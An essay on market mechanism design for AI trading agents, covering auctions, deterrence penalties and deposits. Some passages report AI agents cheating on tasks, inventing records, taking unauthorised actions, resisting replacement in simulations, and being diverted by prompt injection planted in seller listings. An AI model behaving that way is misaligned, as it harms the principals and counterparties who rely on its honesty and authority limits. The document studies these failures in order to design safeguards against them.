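# Treating AI agents as untrusted participants: designing market rules that do not depend on honesty

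## Designing rules for participants whose honesty is not assumed

Designers of markets and other institutions who treat AI agents as untrusted participants look for rules under which a selfish or mistaken participant does no harm, without relying on anyone's good intentions. An AI agent here is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as bidding or paying with little supervision, on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of how such agents may affect markets, notes that they already shop, negotiate and search product listings, though imperfectly.

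An untrusted participant is one whose honesty and competence the rules do not depend on, though it may well be both honest and competent. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer does not suspect either signatory of theft. It requires both so that it does not have to determine whether each one is honest.

Training or instructing agents to be honest helps where it works, but the designer of an open market writes only the market's rules, and other people write the agents' instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues that in open ecosystems generally, nobody can assume that every participant has received the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff will survive stronger pressure to optimise. A 2026 forum post, *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, applies this reasoning to AI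 agents that trade on blockchains.

### Hume's maxim

The idea is much older than computers. Its best-known statement is in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, an essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume that the National Constitution Center dates to 1741. Hume reported that political writers had a maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave, with no aim but his private interest, and use that interest to make him serve the public. Without such an arrangement, citizens' only security is the good will of their rulers, which Hume considered no security at all. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the phrase.

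Hume found it strange that the maxim that every man should be presumed a knave could hold in politics and yet be "false in fact". He explained this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a man much less when he acts for a party than when he acts for himself, because his own side will approve of whatever serves it. And since a senate decides by majority vote, self-interest has only to sway the majority for the whole body to act as if no member cared about the public.

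The maxim is a rule for designers, not a description of people. Guarding against knaves who never turn up wastes some effort, but a constitution that relies on honest rulers may not recover if it gets knaves. Whether the precautions take so little effort is disputed, and the objections bear on how far to rely on the agents' own honesty.

Hume's own test case depends mostly on private interest but partly on honesty, which his maxim does not assume. The House of Commons, he argued, could have taken over the entire British constitution by attaching conditions to every grant of money. It held back because the Crown could offer offices to individual members, which set their private interest against that of the House. But he added that the Crown also needed the help of the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

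### Choosing the rules of the game

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that turns advice like Hume's into something one can calculate. Most economic analysis takes the rules as given and predicts what people will do under them. A mechanism designer starts from the desired outcome and works backwards to rules that would produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what participants may do and what outcome follows from each combination of actions. Auctions, voting systems and procedures for awarding building contracts are all mechanisms. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the field began with Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

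Participants know things the designer does not, such as their costs, abilities or aims, and this private information makes the designer's job hard. The designer can ask for it, but the participants' answers will depend on what they expect to happen as a result.

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), separates two difficulties. The first is hidden information, or adverse selection, where people need a reason to report honestly what only they know. The second is hidden action, or moral hazard, where people need a reason to do what they agreed to do when nobody can watch them. A builder who overstates his costs in a tender exploits hidden information. If he then uses thinner steel than he agreed to and covers it with plaster, he exploits hidden action.

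A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully or acting as asked. It meets the participation condition if an honest participant gains at least as much by taking part as by staying out. A designer usually needs both. For example, a ruinous fine for every complaint, justified or not, would discourage cheating but also drive honest sellers out of the market.

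Myerson's lecture gives an example in which a reasonable rule fails. A seller has one object, worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own. Both report their values to a neutral go-between, who arranges a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, at the price halfway between the two reports.

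Suppose a rule sets the price halfway between the values that the buyer and seller report. A seller to whom the object is worth nothing faces a buyer who is equally likely to value it at $20 or $100 and who reports that value honestly. If the seller is honest too, he sells for $10 or $50, averaging $30. If he claims that the object is worth $80 to him, he loses the sale when the buyer values it at $20, but he gets $90 when the buyer values it at $100. His average is then $45, which is $15 more than he makes by being honest.

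Myerson's repair makes it less profitable to claim to be a reluctant trader (a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20). When exactly one trader makes that claim, the sale goes through with probability only 5/6, at a price that leaves the other trader a gain of $20. Two eager traders still always trade at $50. A seller to whom the object is worthless now expects ½ × 5/6 × $20 + ½ × $50 = $33.33 from honesty and ½ × 5/6 × $80 = $33.33 from lying, so he gains nothing by lying. However, there is now one chance in twelve that the traders miss a sale both would have welcomed. Such losses are hard to avoid. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism can make truth-telling every participant's best choice whatever the others do, satisfy the participation condition, and still capture all the available gains from trade.

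Several economists independently discovered the revelation principle in the 1970s. It holds that a designer can use an incentive-compatible mechanism, in which participants do best by reporting their private information truthfully, to reach any outcome that rational participants would reach under any other mechanism, even by lying and disobeying. A designer who wants to know what any rules could achieve therefore needs to study only incentive-compatible mechanisms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cautions that the same rules may also allow other, worse outcomes from which no participant has a reason to depart, and that the principle does not rule them out.

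### An auction in which the truth pays

In Myerson's example, honesty is the best policy only if the other trader is honest too. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that each bidder should then bid exactly what the item is worth to it, whether or not the others bid honestly (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, 2020).

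Suppose an item is worth 90 to an agent's principal. The table gives the principal's profit for three possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Agent bids 75 | Agent bids 90 | Agent bids 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding 75 instead of 90 changes the result only when the best rival bid falls between those two numbers, and then the agent misses a profit. Bidding 105 changes the result only when the best rival bid falls between 90 and 105, and then the agent wins at a loss. No column ever beats the middle one, where the agent bids 90. Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) use the same argument to prove this for any value and any rival bid. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy because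 it is best regardless of what the others do.

In the more familiar first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that bids its full value of 90 gains nothing even if it wins, so it has to bid lower, and it must guess about its rivals to decide how much lower. Under Vickrey's rule it doesn't need to guess. The item goes to whoever values it most, a truthful bidder never loses money, and the auctioneer gets honest bids from entirely selfish bidders without checking them.

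The result holds only if each bidder knows what the item is worth to it and bidders do not collude or bid under several names. Bidders must also recognize what is in their own interest, or at least act as if they do, and this cannot be taken for granted with AI agents.

### What an AI agent adds

A human trader who cheats keeps the money and can be made to give it back. With an AI agent, these roles are split between different parties. The agent acts for a principal but is run by an operator, who can change its model, instructions and permissions and who may or may not be the principal. Shahidi and colleagues contrast agents that users bring to a platform with "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to its visitors and which may steer them towards whatever suits the platform. Penalising the user of a borrowed agent does not reach the party that could correct its behaviour. The law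 offers limited help so far. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the registration systems that let courts identify people and firms, and that few legal regimes hold anyone liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent.

An AI agent also owns nothing unless someone gives it assets. Hadfield and Koh observe that if courts treated AI agents as legal persons, the agents would need assets in their own name that a court could seize. It is unclear how a fine would influence software, which does not enjoy being paid. Kolt (2026), who studies AI agents through the law of agency, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all work poorly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

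Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, are more hopeful. On one reading they offer, an AI system's "preferences" are only shorthand for coherent behaviour. If its choices are consistent enough, they can be described as maximising something, and incentives can then shift them. Although the designer in their model knows neither the agent's aims nor its abilities, a form of the revelation principle still holds, adjusted because a capable agent can pose as a weak one but not the reverse. This approach depends on the agent's choices being consistent, and Hadfield and Koh cite work that disputes whether language models have stable preferences. Until that is settled, a penalty looks safer when it falls on a principal or operator with something to lose.

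A single party can also enter a market as many agents, because copying software costs almost nothing. Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time, and Hadfield and Koh stress that such errors do not cancel out across a market as independent human errors might. Copying can also help the designer. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* proposes tests in which a tester runs a system many times, resetting its memory each time so that the system cannot tell how often it has already played.

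An agent may also make mistakes with full confidence. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had language models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders, each with a value between $0 and $49. Four older models bid too low on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30, while newer models came within about three cents of their value. The researchers then reworded the rule without changing the auction, describing the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value before, now missed it by $8.70 on average. In 145 of its plans, concentrated under this wording, it had correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, which was the wrong auction. The same wording did not affect GPT-5.

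*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a similar split between two small models in another truthful auction. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other's winning bid matched its value in only one of 30. The item went to the right bidder every time, so an auction can still allocate an item correctly when a model doesn't bid truthfully. Vickrey proved that bidders should bid their true value, but researchers have to test whether a particular model does.

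The rewording in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was not malicious, but in a real market much of what an agent reads, including listings, messages and contract terms, comes from parties who want its principal's money. An agent may act on a sentence planted in a product description as though its principal had written it. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade, and they compare the likely tactics to the tricks used to raise web pages in search rankings. A designer who guards only against selfish agents therefore overlooks agents that are confused or controlled by someone else.

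### The data-set trade

One small sale, the data-set trade, is enough to test most of the remedies. A seller's AI agent offers a data set for 100. Producing a genuine set costs the seller 60, while filling the file with plausible invented records costs 10. The buyer values a genuine set at 150 and a fake at 0, and has to pay before it can tell which one it has received. The seller's figures combine those of the agent and its principal.

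| | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine data set | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Undetected fake | 90 | −100 | −10 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest sale leaves both sides better off, so the participation condition holds. The trade is not incentive compatible, because an undetected fake earns the seller 50 more than honest work. Faking the records is a hidden action. There may also be hidden information, since the buyer does not know whether the seller can produce genuine records.

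The buyer can do the same arithmetic. Paying 100 for something worth either 150 or nothing makes sense only if the chance of a genuine set is at least two in three. If the seller's agent maximises profit, that chance is zero. The buyer therefore stays away, and both sides lose their share of the 90 that an honest sale would have created. An agent that delivers a worthless file by mistake and reports the job complete also costs the buyer 100.

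## How AI agents behave when they trade

A market designer has to consider why a seller's agent might sell a worthless data set, even though the buyer loses the same amount whatever the cause, because a rule that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent another. The agent may be faithfully serving a selfish principal, pursuing aims of its own, or making a mistake. It may also have acted on text that a counterparty planted, or someone may have built it to do harm.

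### Five kinds of failure

Economists are most familiar with the case of a selfish principal. Suppose a seller tells its agent to maximise profit, and the agent fakes the data because fake data earns 50 more than genuine data. The agent is doing what the seller wants, so the market designer can influence it by changing how much the seller earns from faking. If penalties for faking cost the seller more than 50 on average, a faithful agent will deliver genuine data.

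An AI agent can cause harm even when its principal asked for nothing improper. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run simulated businesses with the goal of making money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose. They often resorted to harmful options, including activity on the dark web. A principal who said only "make money" might be horrified by this, or might have deliberately avoided asking about the agent's methods. The market designer usually can't find out which, but doesn't need to if the rules penalize the principal in both cases.

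An agent has aims of its own when it pursues something that its principal would not want. For example, an agent rewarded in training for marking tasks as complete might invent records to complete a sale, even though the seller it works for would rather lose the sale than its reputation. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, collect evidence that language models can behave this way. Much of it comes from simulations in which a model's assigned goal conflicts with its continued operation, for instance because the model learns that it faces replacement. These simulations show what models can do when provoked, but they provide little evidence of how often models do it in ordinary trade. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026), provides some evidence from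 agents working on the internet, reporting a UK evaluation in which they took unauthorised actions.

Fining the principal gives it a reason to supervise, restrict or replace such an agent, but does not change what the agent pursues. The principal can act only after it notices the problem. The rules therefore need checks on the work itself and limits on what an agent can do alone.

AI agents also make ordinary mistakes when they trade. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office and concluded that Claude made too many mistakes to run it successfully. *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts an older case from 2011, in which two simple programs priced the same biology textbook on Amazon. One set its price at 1.27 times its competitor's, and the other at 0.998 times. Each full round of adjustments raised both prices by about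 27%, until the book was listed at $23,698,655.93.

Neither bookseller stood to gain from that price, so there was no incentive for a fine to offset. A fine might have persuaded them to test their programs, but a price ceiling would have stopped the spiral directly. Heavy fines for mistakes could also drive out honest sellers whose agents occasionally make them. Designers can use formal models of error to help decide how many mistakes to tolerate.

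When a counterparty's text steers an agent, the agent's own principal is often the victim. In a Wall Street Journal newsroom, journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Fining the shop's owner for the agent's behaviour would add to the owner's loss. In the data-set trade, a buyer might write to the seller's agent that the price has been cut to 1. The seller can protect itself with a minimum price of 60, enforced by ordinary software that the agent cannot change. A seller could also use the trick on a buyer's agent, by including a sentence in the listing that says an inspector has already approved the file.

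Microsoft researchers tested tricks of this second kind in Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents look for suitable businesses and pay them. Some sellers used ordinary persuasion, such as false credentials or claims of popularity. Others wrote text meant to override the buying agent's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tricks. With GPT-4o and two smaller models whose weights anyone can download, prompt injection diverted every payment to the manipulative seller, and some of the ordinary persuasion also worked on the two smaller models. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the results show that models in the same market can differ widely in how easily they are manipulated.

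An agent built to do harm may not care about profiting from the trade. Obtaining such an agent takes no advanced skill, since Hollbeck and colleagues included two models from which someone had removed the safeguards. Suppose a rival firm gains 500 if the buyer's research fails. It will spend 10 on a fake data set and forfeit a deposit of 200, which is money a participant puts up in advance and loses if it is found to have cheated. The designer rarely knows how much an attacker stands to gain, so no deposit is certain to be large enough. But the rules can limit the damage any one participant can cause before somebody notices.

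It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent that delivered invented records was greedy, confused or hijacked, because the records look the same in each case. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why even the party that delegated the work may not know. The agent has seen material that its supervisor has not. Nobody can easily read its reasons off the numbers that make up the model. The agent's explanations usually come after its decisions and may leave out much of the reasoning. A rule that applies only to deliberate fraud would require the market to determine intent, which even experts with full access to the model might not be able to do. It is easier to make rules about what an agent delivered, what it paid and what it had permission to do.

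### Do AI agents respond to incentives?

Principals and operators can lose money, and most of them mind. Whether a reward or penalty can influence the agent itself is disputed.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that a designer can treat an agent's behaviour as if it came from preferences and beliefs, without knowing how the model works inside. Auctioneers do much the same with human bidders, raising revenue without understanding how their brains produce a bid. Read literally, an AI system's preferences are the rewards used to train it. But developers first reward a model for predicting the next piece of text and then adjust it in complicated ways, so even a complete record of the rewards might not reveal what the finished model pursues. Read metaphorically, "preferences" just means that the agent makes consistent choices. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to encourage this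 consistency, since erratic agents are worth less.

The idea can also be read as a target for developers, who could train agents to respond predictably to announced rewards and penalties. The theory would then describe the agents that a market ought to admit, even if few present ones fit it. This does not help a designer who has to deal with agents that don't fit.

Illingworth rejects treating AI agents as players in a game. An agent, he writes, has no preferences, no reputation and no fear of being wrong. He argues that the prisoner's dilemma works only because both prisoners fear punishment, so it fails when one player has nothing to lose. He cites a negotiating agent, tested by Stanford researchers, that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900, leaving the human with the loss. In his view, the real game is between the user and the company that deployed the agent.

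Game theory requires players' choices to depend on the payoffs, but it does not require players to feel anything. Illingworth's claim about the theory is therefore too strong, though he is right about who pays. A chess program does not mind losing, but it still responds to incentives, for example by capturing an undefended queen. The two Amazon pricing programs did not respond to incentives, because they would have applied their formulas at any level of profit. So an agent can be a player in the game-theoretic sense in one market and not in another, and testing is the only way to find out.

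A penalty can also work in several ways. The agent may read about it in the market's rules and immediately choose differently. A developer may later change the agent by using the losses as a training signal. Or the operator may switch to another model to avoid further penalties. Bergemann and colleagues also include permissions among the designer's tools, since forbidding an action is the extreme case of making it unattractive. A permission that software enforces will hold even if Illingworth is right that the agent cares about nothing.

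For the first route to work reliably, an agent's choices have to be consistent. Bergemann and colleagues cite two studies that suggest they often are. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a GPT model to divide budgets in decisions about risk, timing, other people and food. Its choices were more consistent with maximising a fixed set of preferences than those of human subjects, though the result was sensitive to the wording of the questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models made more coherent choices.

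Agents' sensitivity to wording matters more to a market designer than their high scores. Zhu and colleagues still found this sensitivity when they reworded their auction rule. An agent can behave consistently under any one description of a rule and still change its behavior when the same rule is described differently. A designer who wants a penalty to deter should therefore test its wording as well as its amount.

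### Contributing to a common pot

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave in a public goods game, a social dilemma in which each participant gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, whether or not they had contributed. In a group of seven, each token contributed adds 1.6 tokens to the pot but returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it.

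Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups. Members of one group could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from its target. The other group had no rewards or punishments. Including another 20 tokens that each agent received for this stage, everyone would end a round with 52 tokens if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for.

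| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | As a share | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 94% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 74% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 72% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 69% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 63% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 55% | 0% | 41.5 |
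| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 46% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 46% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 27% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are conventional models, which answer directly. The rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. People in the 2006 experiment that the game was based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

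o1-mini had nothing at stake in Illingworth's sense, because the tokens bought nothing and no agent kept them afterwards, but it still free-rode. It explained one decision by noting that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", and it mentioned that its group had no means of enforcing cooperation. The conventional models did not free-ride, and they earned more because their groups produced more to share.

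Sanctions might not have made o1-mini cooperate. The agents chose their own groups, and o1-mini chose the one without sanctions 72% of the time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sanctions from the habits of the agents that opted for them. Leaving punishment to the agents is also unsafe. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed well over half its tokens, but because the agents punished each other, it ended up with 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. That figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, while the other models played five. Most of the models instead rewarded far more often than they punished, whereas the human participants mainly punished.

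Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the experiment in early 2025. All nine versions are now old, and reasoning has since become standard in leading models, so the table does not show how any current model would play. It is still evidence against the idea that better reasoning alone will make agents more cooperative. CoopEval, a benchmark of social dilemmas, also found that models defect when no mechanism is present.

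### Bargaining on behalf of real people

Unlike the agents in the public goods game, those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) acted for human principals. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without asking their principals for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

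The company ran three more copies of the market at the same time. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

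The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Nobody had cheated, so an honesty requirement would have changed nothing. Complaints or customer ratings would not have revealed the problem either. A market designer can make bargaining skill matter less by using posted prices or a second-price auction.

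Even then, an agent has to know what the item is worth to its principal, and often it does not. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After a chat of about five minutes with each employee, an agent tried to trade for a book that the employee would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent ranked the same books as it thought the employee would. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as the employee 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

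Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they served. A truthful mechanism would not fix this, because an agent reporting honestly would still have to guess at what it didn't know.

In both experiments, the choice of model also affected bargaining results more than the instructions did. In Project Deal, some people told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. If honesty works the same way, which neither experiment tested, a penalty will improve honesty more if it leads someone to change the model than if it leads a principal to add a stern instruction to the prompt.

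The agents sometimes made things up. One of them, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, blamed a slow reply on moving into a new home. This invention was harmless, and the outing went ahead. Inventing details about goods for sale, however, would be misrepresentation, even without any intent to deceive. The participants in Project Deal were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the setting especially competitive or adversarial.

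Even when every agent serves its own user, the group can do badly. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four simulated settings in which several users' agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, though how much they did so varied considerably by model. A rule that prevented agents from placing the food order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again did.

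### When anyone can enter

Anthropic decided which model each person in its market would use, but the designer of an open market has no such control. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a vast economy of AI agents is likely to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. The organiser of a market in that economy would have to accept whichever agents took part.

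The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, includes how often agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. The rates varied widely between models, from 0.8% to 62.8%. The scenarios were not sales of data sets, and a model that cuts corners on a task may behave differently towards a customer. But suppose, for illustration, that each model would fake the data set as often as it cheated in Gray Swan's tests. The expected results per sale would then be as follows.

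| Model running the seller's agent | Chance of a fake | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 49 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 44 | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 38 | 44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | −26 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | −44 | 71 |

A buyer who knew which model each seller used would trade with the first three and avoid the last two. Without that information, the buyer has to decide based on the mix of models among sellers. If half the sellers used GPT-6.2 Astra and half used Gemini 3.8 Flash, the buyer would gain about 2 per sale on average. Once the share using Gemini 3.8 Flash passed roughly 52%, buying would lose money, and sellers with reliable agents would lose their customers too. An average cheating rate measured today is therefore a poor basis for market rules, because a small change in the mix can be enough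 to close the market.

The last column suggests which way it would change. Without penalties, a seller earns 31 more per sale with the model that cheats most than with the one that cheats least. A seller that chooses its software by profit can therefore end up with the model that cheats most, even if it acts in good faith and never orders a fake. The choice of model is then itself a hidden action, which the principal or operator takes before the agent does anything.

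Google made both the model with the 8.0% rate and the one with the 62.8% rate, so admitting only trusted developers would not solve this. Screening models for general ability would not be enough either. Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar*, which describes software for repeating a published market simulation, reports that a model's reasoning ability did not predict how far it contributed to market failures. A list of approved models would be more precise, but the market would have to verify which model was running, and the operator could replace it after admission. It is safer to write rules that would protect the buyer even if the seller's agent used a model from the bottom row of the table, and that would cost a seller using one from the top row no more than the 40 it earns from an honest sale.

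## Setting penalties so that cheating does not pay

A seller saves 50 by faking its data set. To make faking unprofitable, the chance of detecting the fake multiplied by the seller's loss if caught must be more than 50.

### The deterrence condition

Let P be the price, K the cost that faking saves, s the chance that a check exposes a fake, and F a penalty that the seller pays on top of refunding the price. Suppose for now that checks never find fault with genuine work. An honest seller earns 40. A seller that fakes earns 90 if nobody notices, but with probability s it has to hand over P + F, so on average it earns 90 − s(100 + F). Honesty is at least as profitable when

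s × (P + F) ≥ K, or equivalently F ≥ K/s − P.

Suppose the price P is 100, faking saves the seller K = 50, and the chance of being caught is s = 0.2. The penalty must then be at least 50/0.2 − 100 = 150. At exactly 150, a seller that fakes earns 90 − 0.2 × 250 = 40 on average, the same as an honest one, and any larger penalty makes faking less profitable than honesty. Without a penalty, the seller risks only the price, and s must be at least 50/100 = 0.5. If the seller has only 80 to lose besides the price, s must be at least 50/180, or about 0.28.

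The extra penalty of 150 is necessary only because four fakes in five escape detection. If every fake in the data-set trade were caught, the refund of 100 would more than cancel the 50 saved by cheating. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that a fine equal to the harm is enough when enforcers catch every offender.

A penalty of 150 deters only sellers who could have done the work. A seller with no genuine data compares faking with staying out of the market, and it still expects to earn 40 per fake. To deter it, F must reach 90/0.2 − 100 = 350. The designer may not know any seller's costs, but it knows the price, which is the most anyone can gain from a fake. Setting K equal to P gives F = 100/0.2 − 100 = 400, which makes faking unprofitable for every seller, whatever its costs or abilities.

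### Frequent checks or heavy penalties

Since only the product s × (P + F) matters, a designer can replace frequent checks with a heavier penalty. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) works out which mix is cheapest. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders care only about their average loss, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves on enforcement. Repeating the step saves more, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously. Becker thought the same saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them harshly.

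Suppose that checking a data set costs 20 and always exposes a fake, so s is the share of sales that the market checks. Checking half of all sales costs 10 per sale on average, and checking 1% costs only 0.20. But the seller also has to be able to pay the penalty. The surest guarantee is a deposit, which the seller can't use for anything else while it is locked. If the seller's capital costs 12% a year and each deposit is locked for a month, holding the deposit costs 1% of its value per sale.

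| Share of sales checked | Smallest deposit | Checking cost per sale | Cost of holding the deposit | Total cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 150 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 16% | 213 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 400 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 900 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 4,900 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 49.2 |

The cheapest policy here is to check about 16% of sales. Checking fewer would add more to the cost of holding the deposit than it would save on checking. If the market checked only 1% of sales, the deposit would cost an honest seller 49, more than the 40 it earns, so the seller would leave.

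Becker made an exception for offenders who enjoy risk, since a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a heavier punishment does. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly found this true of offenders in general. An AI agent, or the person running it, may not give a 1% chance of losing 4,900 the weight it has in the formula.

### Disputes over guilt

Heavy penalties also make guilt harder to establish. Becker pointed out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Suppose a market moves from checking 20% of sales with a penalty of 150 to checking 10% with a penalty of 400. If its arbitrators then demand such strong proof that half of the exposed fakes go unpunished, s is 5% rather than 10%. The expected loss from faking is 0.05 × 500 = 25, half of what deterrence requires. An honest seller also loses more when a check wrongly finds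 fault with its work.

The buyer is an untrusted participant too. If it receives both the refund of 100 and the penalty of 150, it can gain 250 by persuading an arbitrator that a good data set is fake. A market can discourage this by requiring the accuser to post a bond, which it loses if the claim fails. If one false accusation in ten succeeded, the bond would have to be at least 0.1 × 250/0.9, or about 28, to make false accusations unprofitable on average.

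Paying penalties to buyers does not guarantee that they will check, either. If a check costs 20 and exposing a fake brings in 250, checking is worthwhile only when more than 8% of data sets are fake. An effective penalty will push the rate below 8%, but buyers will then stop checking and faking will become profitable again. The market operator therefore has to commit to random checks and pay for them, perhaps from a fee on every sale.

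### Who bears the penalty

An AI agent has no wealth, so a fine has to fall on someone who has wealth and can change how the agent behaves. Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another and can't see how it is done. The standard remedy is to tie pay to a result that others can observe, which Rauba and colleagues illustrate with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a 2/3 chance of finding gold worth $2,000 and otherwise finds $500 worth. If he shirks, his chance of the richer find drops to 1/3. On a fixed wage he shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the richer find gets him to work hard and raises that profit to about $1,433, though the owner never sees him working. A penalty for a fake data set ties the seller's pay to an observable result in the same way.

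Rauba and colleagues want to apply this directly to language models, with a human or a supervising model as the principal and the model doing the work as the agent. They argue that maximising behaviour is often a more natural assumption for these models than for people, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But that objective is different from the bonus or fine set in a particular market, and they also acknowledge that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to enter a contract. The approach is easier to justify when the party under contract is the operator, who has money to lose.

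*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk, which is not always the operator. The provider of an agent would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's authority and for failing to keep the required logs. By the same reasoning, a principal who orders fake records should pay the penalty for them. If a market can't tell whether the principal or the operator is at fault, it can take the money from whoever posted the deposit and let the two settle the loss between themselves.

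Customers who are liable for a loss caused by their agent may find it hard to recover the money from the agent's developer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that business terms issued by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 cap the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A small customer whose agent causes a large loss would therefore recover little of it from the developer.

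### Sellers with little to lose

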